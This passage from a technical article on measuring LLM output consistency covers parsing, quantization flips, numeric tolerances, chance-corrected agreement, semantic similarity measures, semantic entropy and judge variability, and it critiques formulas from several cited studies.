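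Some testers use a second language model as the parser. It handles unusual formatting better, but its output can also vary between runs. Running it several times on the same saved text shows how much variation it adds. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to extract the letter of a multiple-choice answer, with a list of text patterns as a fallback. The first pattern, as printed, matches the word "answer", then a colon or space, then any letter. It would therefore extract the letter I from both "The answer is B" and "The answer is C", so two runs that disagree would appear to agree. This flaw probably had little effect on the paper's results, because the patterns are used only when GPT-4o-mini returns nothing.

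Testers also need a rule for outputs from which they can't extract an answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on 97.6% of EuroLLM-1.7B's outputs on a set of science questions and on none of EuroLLM-9B's. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts failed extractions as wrong answers, while *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out.

Suppose we measure repeatability by running a prompt ten times, and we extract the answer B from eight outputs and no answer from the other two. Excluding those two gives perfect agreement, whereas counting "no answer" as a separate answer does not. But if none of the ten outputs yields an answer, counting "no answer" as an answer gives perfect agreement. The same happens when a parser fills in a default answer, such as "no", whenever it finds nothing.

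A short output limit can cause this on a large scale. In another of Verma's tests, every output hit an eight-token limit, and accuracy was 0.08%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% of outputs hit it, and accuracy was 93.18%. A repeatability test at the lower limit could have shown nearly perfect agreement between empty answers. Testers should therefore publish the share of failed extractions and check a sample by hand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* describes such a check on 500 outputs. The parser extracted an answer 98.7% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

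### Raw and parsed agreement at temperature 0

Atil and colleagues, who first posted their study in 2024, compared agreement in the full text with agreement in the parsed answer. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions each. They ran every question ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. These are some of the results with examples:

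| Model and task | Raw unanimity | Parsed unanimity | Right in at least one run | Right in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ruin names | 0% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o, college math | 0% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, public relations | 82.7% | 87.3% | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college math | 0% | 7.0% | 75.0% | 3.0% |

In the "ruin names" task, a model picks the humorous edit of a band name or movie title. GPT-4o answered each of the 250 questions ten times. No question got ten identical responses, but GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times on 95.2% of the questions, so nearly all the variation was in the wording. In college math, half of its answers changed as well.

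Parsed unanimity should never be lower than raw unanimity, since identical texts contain identical answers. But in one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo on "ruin names" without examples, Atil and colleagues report 97.2% raw and 95.6% parsed unanimity. This points to an error in the parser or the table. They acknowledge that their parser has many hard-coded parts.

The last two columns of the table give the study's BestAcc and WorstAcc. BestAcc counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and WorstAcc only if all ten did. For Mixtral on college math, they are 75% and 3%. Each bound combines answers from different runs, so no single run need have scored 75% or 3%, although the study's discussion describes the 72-point gap as the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. If every question were right in exactly five of the ten runs, for example, all ten runs could score 50%, while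 BestAcc would be 100% and WorstAcc 0%.

The largest differences between actual runs were about 15 points, and chance alone can produce differences of roughly this size on a short test. GPT-4o answered 44 of the 100 college math questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. If each of those 44 results were an independent coin toss, the best and worst of ten runs would differ by about 10 points on average.

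The gap between the bounds is the share of questions that were right in some runs and wrong in others. Mixtral's answers changed on 93% of the college math questions, and the gap was 72 percentage points, so on the remaining 21% of questions its answers varied but were always wrong. The same subtraction can expose a parsing problem. The "navigation" task has only two options, so switching between them must change whether the answer is right. Yet on six of its 250 questions, Mixtral's parsed answers varied while remaining wrong in every run, so there must have been a third outcome, such as an output with no valid answer.

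The link noted earlier between longer outputs and lower agreement held for each of the five models separately. When the prompt included examples, parsed agreement also tended to be higher for more accurate models and for tasks that models answered more accurately.

Later tests on servers the researchers controlled found smaller effects. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command on 25,282 questions. Between runs, 1.31% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and overall accuracy changed by 0.02 points. Changing the engine, the number of GPUs or the GPU model raised the share of changed answers to between 2.4% and 2.8%. These figures come from pairs of runs on a large test, so they should be lower than differences across ten runs on a hosted endpoint. Reasoning models can vary much more.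 Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy differences of up to 9% when they changed the GPUs and the batch size.

### Equal accuracy from different answers

Suppose the same 100 questions are run in two environments, and ten answers change from wrong to right while ten others change from right to wrong. Accuracy is unchanged, but the disagreement rate, the share of prompts on which the two environments give different extracted answers, is at least 20%. It is higher if some answers also change from one wrong option to another.

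If $b$ answers go from right to wrong, $c$ go from wrong to right, and $w$ change from one wrong answer to another, then for $n$ questions:

$$\text{accuracy change} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{disagreement rate} = \frac{b+c+w}{n}.$$

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, calculate how much two equally accurate models can differ in which questions they get right. If both have accuracy $\alpha$, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$ to $\alpha$. At 60% accuracy, that share can be as low as 20%. The models then give different answers to the other 80% of questions, because only one of them is right on each.

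Much of the evidence on changed answers comes from studies of quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized models with their 16-bit originals and measured "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped.

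Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, even though a right answer can become wrong in several ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's confidence. The probability gap between its first and second choices is smaller when it is wrong, so its wrong answers change more easily. With one 4-bit method, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If it had started with 600 of 1,000 questions right, 30 right answers would have become wrong and 53 wrong answers would have changed. Choosing at random among the other three options would make only about 18 of those 53 right, so the near balance also requires changed answers to land on the right option more often than chance. This is plausible because the model does not assign the remaining options equal probabilities.

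Researchers count different things as "flips". Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another; including them would have raised their figures by 19% to 43% on three of the tasks. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) also counts only changes between right and wrong. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, include every changed answer, so their flip rate is a disagreement rate. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counts changes in the most probable next token.

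Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options, so their results don't depend on a text parser. This table compares four quantized versions of the larger model with the original on 31,275 questions:

| Version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Net change | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, Q8_0 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 | 0.8% |
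| 8-bit, FP8 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 | 1.7% |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 | 3.2% |
| 4-bit, NVFP4 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 | 4.8% |

Q4_K_M changed 1,000 answers, almost four times as many as Q8_0, even though its accuracy was the closest to the original's, with a net loss of only six questions.

These counts include the effect of changing the inference engine, which altered about 155 answers by itself. To measure how many answers change without quantization, Blagojevich and Sunderland also restarted servers and changed the engine, batch size and kernel on a subset of 2,400 questions. None of these changes altered more than 22 answers in either model, while 4-bit quantization altered between 84 and 139.

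Kübler and colleagues object to using flips to decide whether a model has become worse, because flips occur even when nothing about the model changes. In their tests, an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 8.71% of scores with no loss of accuracy. Another version, which stored intermediate results in 8 bits, flipped a similar share, 9.03%, but lost 0.79 points.

They instead use McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction. If a change leaves overall accuracy the same, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and the difference between $b$ and $c$ should usually be smaller than about $2\sqrt{b+c}$. For Q4_K_M in the table above, this limit is 59 and the difference is 6, so there is no sign of a loss. For NVFP4, the limit is 73 and the difference is 202, which is far more than chance would explain.

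This test measures quality, but a bank that wants to know how many customers would receive a different decision after a server change needs the disagreement rate, even if the new decisions are right just as often. Some decisions may flip even without the change, and measuring how many do, as Blagojevich and Sunderland did, provides a baseline.

The disagreement rate also depends heavily on the test questions, because answers with low probability change most easily. For the smaller of Blagojevich and Sunderland's models, the top answer had a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions, and these questions accounted for at least 86% of the changes in every quantized version. Kübler and colleagues removed almost half the questions from a large benchmark, all with scores that had never changed in ten randomized runs. This raised the flip rate for a 4-bit model from 20.6% to 31.1% without any change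 to the models. The disagreement rate on a set of difficult questions may therefore be higher than users would see on routine ones.

### Numbers and tolerances

If one run gives 3.14 and another 3.1416, an exact comparison counts a disagreement that may not matter. Testers can allow for this with a tolerance. An absolute tolerance accepts two numbers $x$ and $y$ if $|x-y| \le t$, where $t$ is a fixed amount in the same units. A relative tolerance accepts $x$ if it is close enough to a reference value $r$ in proportion to its size:

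$$|x-r| \le t\,|r|.$$

A relative tolerance suits values that range from very small to very large, but it becomes too strict near zero. If the reference is zero, only zero matches. Python's isclose function avoids this by accepting two numbers if they satisfy either a relative or an absolute tolerance. When neither number is a reference, the tester also has to specify which one to divide by, because the difference between 100 and 105 is 5% of the first and 4.8% of the second.

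Numbers have to be canonicalized before they are compared. "$1.05 million", "1,050,000" and "1,050" in a table of thousands can all be the same amount. A parser that drops the word "million" or "thousand" will compare numbers on different scales, and no sensible tolerance will correct for that. Percentages need similar care, since 5% can appear as 5 or 0.05. Sometimes the question doesn't specify the unit. Peter and colleagues found a math problem that asked for a duration without specifying minutes, so a parser could mark a correct answer in hours as wrong.

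The size of the tolerance should depend on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a company loses one dollar for each dollar of error in an invoice and spends $20 on checking a discrepancy. Checking is worthwhile only if the discrepancy is more than $20. That is 4% of a $500 invoice but 0.02% of a $100,000 invoice, so an absolute tolerance fits this case much better than a relative one. A relative tolerance is better for a medicine dose, where the harm depends on the error in proportion to the dose, while account numbers should match exactly.

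With a numeric tolerance, as with edit distance, two answers can both match a third without matching each other. At a relative tolerance of 5%, 100 and 108 both match 104, but 100 does not match 108. Unanimity therefore needs a fixed reference, such as the correct value or an archived output. Rounding the answers instead works poorly, because rounding to the nearest ten separates 104 from 106 but groups 96 with 104.

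### The factual-drift formula

Khatchadourian and Franco combine a numeric comparison with a check of sources. Their study of financial tasks defines the "factual drift" between two outputs as

$$FD = \mathbb{1}[C_1 \ne C_2] + \mathbb{1}[|x_1 - x_2| > 0.05],$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the sets of documents that the outputs cite, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the numbers they give. Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The idea is sound, since a financial report that gives the same figure but cites a different filing has changed in a way an auditor would care about.

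However, the numeric part does not match the accompanying text. The text describes 0.05 as a 5% tolerance, but the formula uses it as an absolute difference. Revenues of $1,000,000 and $1,000,001 would therefore count as drift, while profit margins of 0.10 and 0.14 would not, although the second is 40% higher. The text also says that any numeric difference counts after canonicalization, which would mean no tolerance.

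The study gives the example of an output that reports $1.05M instead of $1.00M. If the parser converts both figures to dollars, the difference is 50,000, far above the threshold. If it keeps them in millions, the difference is exactly 0.05 and should pass. But in double-precision arithmetic it would fail, because rounding makes 1.05 − 1.00 slightly larger than 0.05.

The sum can be 0, 1 or 2, but Khatchadourian and Franco report the share of runs with any mismatch, so a run with both kinds of mismatch counts once. Reporting the two shares separately would show whether the numbers or the citations changed. The formula also treats each output as having one number. An answer about a bank's annual filing may contain a dozen, and the tester needs to pair each with its counterpart in the other output, for example by requiring named fields. Comparing citations as a set also misses some differences,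 because the sets match even if two outputs cite the same two filings but attach them to opposite claims.

A version that does apply a 5% tolerance would count a mismatch in any field $i$ where

$$|x_i - r_i| > 0.05\,|r_i|,$$

with $r_i$ taken from a fixed reference output. Khatchadourian and Franco already use a fixed reference in their database task, where they check sums against known totals with a 5% tolerance. Whether 5% is appropriate is a separate matter. They justify it by accounting practice, but they also mention SEC-QA, a financial benchmark that allows only 1%.

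### Agreement by chance

When there are few possible answers, some runs will agree by luck. If a model guesses evenly between two options, two runs agree half the time. With ten options, they agree 10% of the time. The chance that all runs agree by luck falls quickly as runs are added. Ten random guesses between two options all match only 0.2% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two sets of labels for this:

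$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each environment kept its overall mix of answers but assigned them without regard to the prompt. To calculate $P_e$, the tester takes each label, multiplies the share of prompts on which one environment gives it by the share for the other, and adds up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

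Suppose two environments answer 100 yes-or-no questions and agree on 90. If each answers yes half the time, $P_e$ is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each answers yes 90% of the time, $P_e$ is 82% and kappa falls to 0.44, even though they still agree on 90 answers. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two people judged whether answers from medical language models were harmful. They agreed on 82.8% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.22. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 78%, which is high because one label was much more common than the other.

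Rababah and colleagues calculate kappa for quantized models based on whether each answer is right, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. Their formula has $1 - P_o$ as the denominator, apparently a misprint, since it would make kappa undefined when agreement is perfect.

Correcting for chance makes sense when comparing tasks with different numbers of options or very uneven answers. It also helps show whether two environments respond to individual prompts in the same way or both just answer yes most of the time. The uncorrected rate is the right measure of how often a user will get a different answer. An endpoint that answers yes to every prompt in every run is perfectly repeatable, but its kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

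## Comparing meaning

Many outputs contain no single answer to extract. Two summaries of a report can mean the same thing with hardly any wording in common, or state opposite conclusions with nearly every word the same. Several measures are designed to score whether two texts mean the same thing, but they can rank the same pairs in opposite orders.

### Five measures on the same answers

Suppose four runs answer a question about whether trucks can cross a bridge:

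- Original: "The bridge is safe for trucks up to 5 tons."
- Paraphrase: "Trucks weighing 5 tons or less can cross it safely."
- Negation: "The bridge is not safe for trucks up to 5 tons."
- Changed figure: "The bridge is safe for trucks up to 15 tons."

Jaccard similarity compares the sets of distinct words in two texts, $A$ and $B$. It divides the number of words they share by the number that appear in either:

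$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The original and the paraphrase share only "trucks", "5" and "tons" out of 17 words, for a score of 0.18. The original and the negation share 10 of 11 words, for a score of 0.91. Unlike edit distance, Jaccard ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" count as identical.

An embedding model converts a whole text into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar content vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors $u$ and $v$ align:

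$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two texts' embedding vectors is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A high score means that the texts have similar topics and wording, but they may still differ in meaning.

*A-VERT* (2025) explains that BERTScore uses a separate vector for each token, computed in context. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages these similarities. It does this in both directions and combines the two averages, $P$ and $R$, as $2PR/(P+R)$. If one word changes, all the other tokens still have close matches, so the score stays high.

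Two-way entailment counts two texts as equivalent only if each entails the other, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. A natural language inference (NLI) model tests each direction by labeling the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Both directions are necessary. Read literally, "the bridge is safe for trucks up to 15 tons" entails "the bridge is safe for trucks up to 5 tons", but the reverse does not follow. The model also needs the question as input, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a question about France's capital, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

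The last measure uses a language model as a judge. The tester gives it both texts and asks whether they mean the same thing, or asks it to score how similar their meanings are. The prompt determines how close the meanings must be for a given answer or score. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), the rubric assigns 76 to 100 points to documents with "nearly identical or identical" meaning, so two long documents that differ in one crucial fact could still score in that range.

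This table compares each answer with the original. The Jaccard scores are exact, the cosine and BERTScore figures are illustrative, and the last two columns show what an error-free model would return.

| Answer | Jaccard | Cosine (illustrative) | BERTScore (illustrative) | Two-way entailment | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Same | Same |
| Negation | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | Different | Different |
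| Changed figure | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.97 | Different | Different |

With any of the three numerical scores, a threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the negation and the changed figure.

Published cosine scores between a statement and its negation can be high. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "Evidence of tumour" with "No evidence of tumour" using three embedding models, which gave scores of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. For "History of diabetes" and its negation, the scores were 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97.

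### Word overlap across repeated runs

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured run-to-run variation ("baseline behavioural drift") using Jaccard similarity and the distinct-output fraction. Nicholson sent open-ended requests, such as one for advice on starting a vegetable garden, to gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's API and to llama3.1-8b on a local GPU. Some tests repeated the prompt exactly, while others used synonyms or made small changes to the wording.

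| Model | Temperature | Prompt | Distinct outputs | Mean Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | Exact | 24.0% | 0.893 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | Perturbed | 57.2% | 0.632 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | Exact | 98.7% | 0.518 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | Perturbed | 100% | 0.440 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0 | Exact | 9.3% | 0.966 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0 | Perturbed | 27.4% | 0.789 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0.7 | Exact | 98.7% | 0.471 |
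| llama3.1-8b | 0.7 | Perturbed | 100% | 0.403 |

The study used one set of 100 prompts with 30 runs each and another of 25 prompts with 20 runs each, but does not report which set produced these results. The number of runs affects the distinct-output fraction, which would be 3.3% with 30 runs and 5% with 20 for a prompt that always returned the same text.

The 24% for gpt-4o-mini corresponds to about seven distinct texts in 30 runs, or five in 20. Nicholson interprets it as the model giving a different output about a quarter of the time, which it does not measure. If 30 runs produce seven distinct texts, two runs picked at random differ at least 37% of the time, and as much as 89% of the time if the texts are equally common.

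The gap between the two models cannot be attributed to the API, because the models and the environments both differ. The llama3.1-8b results at temperature 0.7 are puzzling because the paper reports fixed seeds and a batch size of 1, which should have made nearly all outputs identical if every run used the same seed. Perhaps each run had its own seed, or the seed setting had no effect.

The Jaccard scores also don't show how often the meaning changed. Nicholson describes word-based measures as a conservative lower bound on drift, but notes that they count harmless paraphrases as drift. A score of 0.518 could come from the same gardening advice in new words or from different advice. One prompt is a request for the plot of "a well-known novel", so two runs might describe different books.

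### Clustering and semantic entropy

Entailment can be used to sort a set of outputs into clusters with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues take the outputs one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing cluster. If the output and that member entail each other, the output joins the cluster. If it matches none, it starts a new one. Unanimity, modal share and the pairwise match rate can then be calculated from the clusters instead of from identical strings.

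Semantic entropy summarizes how widely the outputs are spread over the clusters:

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of meaning $c$. The full version estimates $p_c$ from the token probabilities of the outputs in each cluster. Many endpoints don't return token probabilities, so a discrete version uses the share of runs in the cluster.

Suppose ten runs answer the bridge question. Seven give a limit of 5 tons in various wordings, two say the bridge is unsafe and one gives 15 tons. The discrete semantic entropy is

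$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.80.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten runs had the same meaning and $\ln 10 = 2.30$ if they all had different meanings. The pairwise match rate is 48.9%, as it is for any ten runs that split into groups of seven, two and one.

Clustering errors can change these figures greatly. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which some answers gave only the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method separated them, although the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking. If a similar distinction split the seven matching bridge answers into four and three, the entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28 and the pairwise match rate would fall to 22.2%. Wrongly merging clusters lowers the entropy and raises the match rate.

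The order of the outputs can change the clusters. With an imperfect NLI model, as with edit distance, A may match B and B may match C when A and C don't match. If B comes first, A and C both join its cluster, but if A comes first, C starts a cluster of its own. *HEDGE* (2025) avoids this by merging every chain of matches, though this can group two answers that the model classified as different. Entailment also takes more computation than embedding. Checking every pair among ten outputs in both directions takes 90 comparisons, while an embedding model processes each output only once.

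Semantic entropy also tends to be underestimated when there are few runs, because a small sample often misses rare meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) showed this for the discrete version at the usual sample size of ten and proposed a correction. The pairwise match rate does not have this bias.

### From unreliable answers to different environments

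Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. If a model's answers to the same question have many different meanings, the model is probably confabulating. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated without clustering answers by meaning. The method cannot detect an error that a model makes every time.

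Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 to reveal the model's uncertainty. A tester comparing environments to learn what customers will receive should instead use the product's own settings, because randomness added deliberately could hide a small difference caused by the server.

The entropy of each environment is also not enough, because it ignores which meanings occur. One environment could always call the bridge safe and the other always call it unsafe, and both would have an entropy of 0. The tester therefore has to cluster the outputs of both environments together. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of their outputs in cluster $c$, the chance that one output from each has the same meaning is

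$$M = \sum_c p_c q_c.$$

Suppose ten runs in one environment produce "5 tons" seven times, "unsafe" twice and "15 tons" once, while ten runs in another produce "5 tons" twice, "unsafe" seven times and "15 tons" once. Both environments have an entropy of 0.80, but outputs from different environments match only 29% of the time, compared with 48.9% for two runs in the same environment. *Propaganda AI* (2025) similarly reports both the semantic entropy of each model and the divergence between models.

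Farquhar and colleagues advise care when comparing very different models and contexts. Comparing the same open model on two servers is easier, but one provider's system prompt might make answers longer or more hedged. The NLI model could then separate answers by style, which would look like a difference in content.

### Agreement with human readers

In the largest comparison with human ratings, BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures that count shared words and phrases, did about as well as embeddings. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, generated ten responses to each of 100 prompts and asked 2,976 people to rate the similarity of pairs of responses on a six-point scale. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.75 for a sentence-embedding model, 0.74 for BLEU, 0.73 for ROUGE and 0.71 for BERTScore.

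On real chatbot prompts, the correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, depending on the model and the measure. They were mostly higher on questions about short stories, where responses were also shorter. The overall figures may be inflated, because the 4,500 pairs included identical responses, which every measure scores correctly.

A correlation also doesn't show how often a measure classifies a pair correctly. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts and a language model scored how well lists of five responses grouped by meaning. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 but were identical on only 66% of the lists.

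Entailment works fairly well on short answers. McCabe and colleagues had a person sort GPT-4o-mini's answers by meaning, using questions with several possible correct answers. On questions where the answers had more than one meaning, an NLI model agreed with the person on 85% of answer pairs and a language-model judge on 84%. Clustering by embedding distance agreed on 82% at the best thresholds tested and 66% at the loosest.

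Two audits found different errors. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), entailment clustering was 94% accurate, and most of the errors were wordy refusals that had the same meaning but were put in separate clusters. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs that a small NLI model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. A tester who checks only merged pairs will miss pairs that were wrongly separated. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) has a similar limitation. People agreed with its automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs of reworded questions, but the aim was to validate rewordings the check had accepted, so the figures provide little information about those it wrongly rejected.

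For free-form answers, *CLEV* (2025) found that language-model judges came close to the majority view of human raters, while BERTScore rewarded shallow word overlap. BERTScore values also fall in a narrow range. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which graded answers to Greek exam questions, a completely wrong mathematics answer scored 0.70, and every model's average was between 0.64 and 0.71.

### Negations, numbers, long texts and code

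In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a safety check from a working AI agent system. The check was meant to catch changes in meaning when instructions were rewritten, and it flagged any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.60. It caught none of 56 changes in meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Changes to quantities and changes from "must" to "should" were the hardest to separate from faithful rewrites.

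Frias attributes this to how people write. They usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it in mostly new words. In Frias's examples, a natural reversal had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 to the original, and a complete restatement about 0.06. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equally high word overlap, the two best embedding configurations ranked the paraphrase as more similar 79% to 90% of the time. Embeddings therefore contain some information about negation, but differences in wording can outweigh it. The test sets were small and had only one annotator.

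Embedding models can also miss differences in numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test compared answers with questions rather than with each other, but if an embedding barely reflects a figure, comparing embeddings will probably miss a change in that figure between runs. Extracting the numbers and comparing them with a numeric tolerance is safer.

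One important change in a long text can barely lower a word-overlap score. If two reports each use 500 distinct words and differ in one figure, their Jaccard similarity is 499/501, or 0.996. By contrast, a single extra detail prevents two otherwise equivalent reports from entailing each other. Farquhar and colleagues handled biographies by splitting them into individual claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and comparing new answers to those questions. Writing the questions caused most of the errors. A tester comparing two existing outputs can skip that step and check what share of each text's claims is supported by the other text.

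There is little evidence on comparing code. Wu and colleagues excluded coding prompts because their participants might not have been able to judge the responses. In principle, text measures are poorly suited to code, since renaming every variable leaves a program's behavior unchanged, while replacing "<" with "<=" can break it. Running both programs on the same inputs tests their behavior more directly, although two programs can pass the same tests and still differ on an input nobody tried. A judge's explanation is not a dependable substitute for running the programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) checks for cases where a model's yes-or-no verdict on code contradicts its explanation.

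### Choosing a threshold

The default thresholds in software libraries have no general validity. Frias tested five cosine thresholds in use, from 0.30 to 0.95, with nine embedding configurations on two tasks. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on matching pairs and on differing pairs, was 52.5%, compared with 50% for always giving the same verdict. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 70%.

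A better threshold comes from labeled pairs. The tester collects pairs of outputs from the actual task, has at least two people mark each pair as equivalent or not, chooses the threshold on one part of the data, and measures the error rates on the rest. The pairs need to include negations, changed figures, and paraphrases with little shared wording, even if the tester has to write some of them.

The labels also allow a correction. Let $s$ be the share of equivalent pairs that the measure accepts and $f$ the share of differing pairs that it wrongly accepts. If it accepts a share $m$ of all pairs in the test, the estimated true match rate is

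$$t = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

With $s$ = 95%, $f$ = 20% and an observed rate of 90%, the estimate is 93%.

This works only if the error rates in the test match those in the labeled pairs, which is not guaranteed. Frias built a check that combined cosine similarity with word overlap and fitted it to one set of examples. Its balanced accuracy was 75% on a second set but 53% on a third, which came from a separate writing session. Replacing the cosine score with an NLI model did not improve the result on the third set.

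### Variation in the judge

A judge is a language model, so its verdict can change even when the texts don't. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at temperature 0, with each model version held constant. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the test. These judges were choosing the better of two responses, which may be harder or easier than deciding whether they mean the same thing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a task closer to comparing meaning, in which a judge decided twice whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The judge changed its verdict on 21 of 200 items.

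Small error rates add up in a unanimity score. Suppose ten outputs all mean the same thing, and a judge that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time compares nine of them with the tenth. If its errors are independent, it will find all ten equivalent only 63% of the time ($0.95^9$). Testers can check the judge by rerunning it on saved outputs, as with a language-model parser. They can also give it pairs of identical texts, for which any reported difference is an error.

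Repeating a judgment does not remove the judge's consistent biases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at temperature 1, but different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. Changing the judge between two measurements can therefore look like drift in the endpoint.

The same is true of embedding and NLI models. *OpenHalDet* (2026) computes semantic entropy with a different entailment model than some earlier work did, and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) gives the same name to a version that clusters by a cosine threshold of 0.75. Two figures called semantic entropy may therefore be based on different definitions of "the same meaning".

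Testers should fix the judge's model version and prompt, the threshold and the clustering rule before comparing environments, and publish all four. A hosted judge may become unavailable. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, but OpenAI later retired it, so McCabe and colleagues had to replace it. A downloaded open-weight model avoids this problem. If a hosted judge is retired, testers who saved the original outputs can use its replacement to score both the old and new outputs.

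## Locating divergence in tokens and probabilities

Comparing finished texts discards most of the evidence in them. Suppose two environments each write 1,000 tokens, and the first 50 match before one continues with "about" and the other with "roughly". Each environment is then continuing a different text, so the later tokens no longer show whether the two would respond alike to the same input. An exact-match test records only that the outputs differ, and edit distance mostly reflects how far they drifted apart after the split. A tester can recover much of the lost information by recording where the outputs split and what probability the model gave each candidate token.

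### Measures up to the first difference

The divergence index is the position of the first token at which two outputs differ. In this example it is 4:

| Position | Token in A | Probability in A | Token in B | Probability in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.90 | The | 0.91 |
| 2 | limit | 0.80 | limit | 0.78 |
| 3 | is | 0.95 | is | 0.95 |
| 4 | about | 0.46 | roughly | 0.46 |

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, a study of inference engines, also use a length-normalized form. They divide the index $k$ by the length of the longer output:

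$$S = \frac{k}{\max(\ell_1, \ell_2)}$$

If A's full output has six tokens and B's has eight, the score is 4/8, or 0.5. Identical outputs score 1. Counting positions from 0 instead of 1 would give 3/8, so a tester working with short outputs should state the convention. Dividing by length also lowers the scores of long outputs. A split at token 50 scores 0.5 in a 100-token output and 0.005 in a 10,000-token one, even if both models are equally stable per token.

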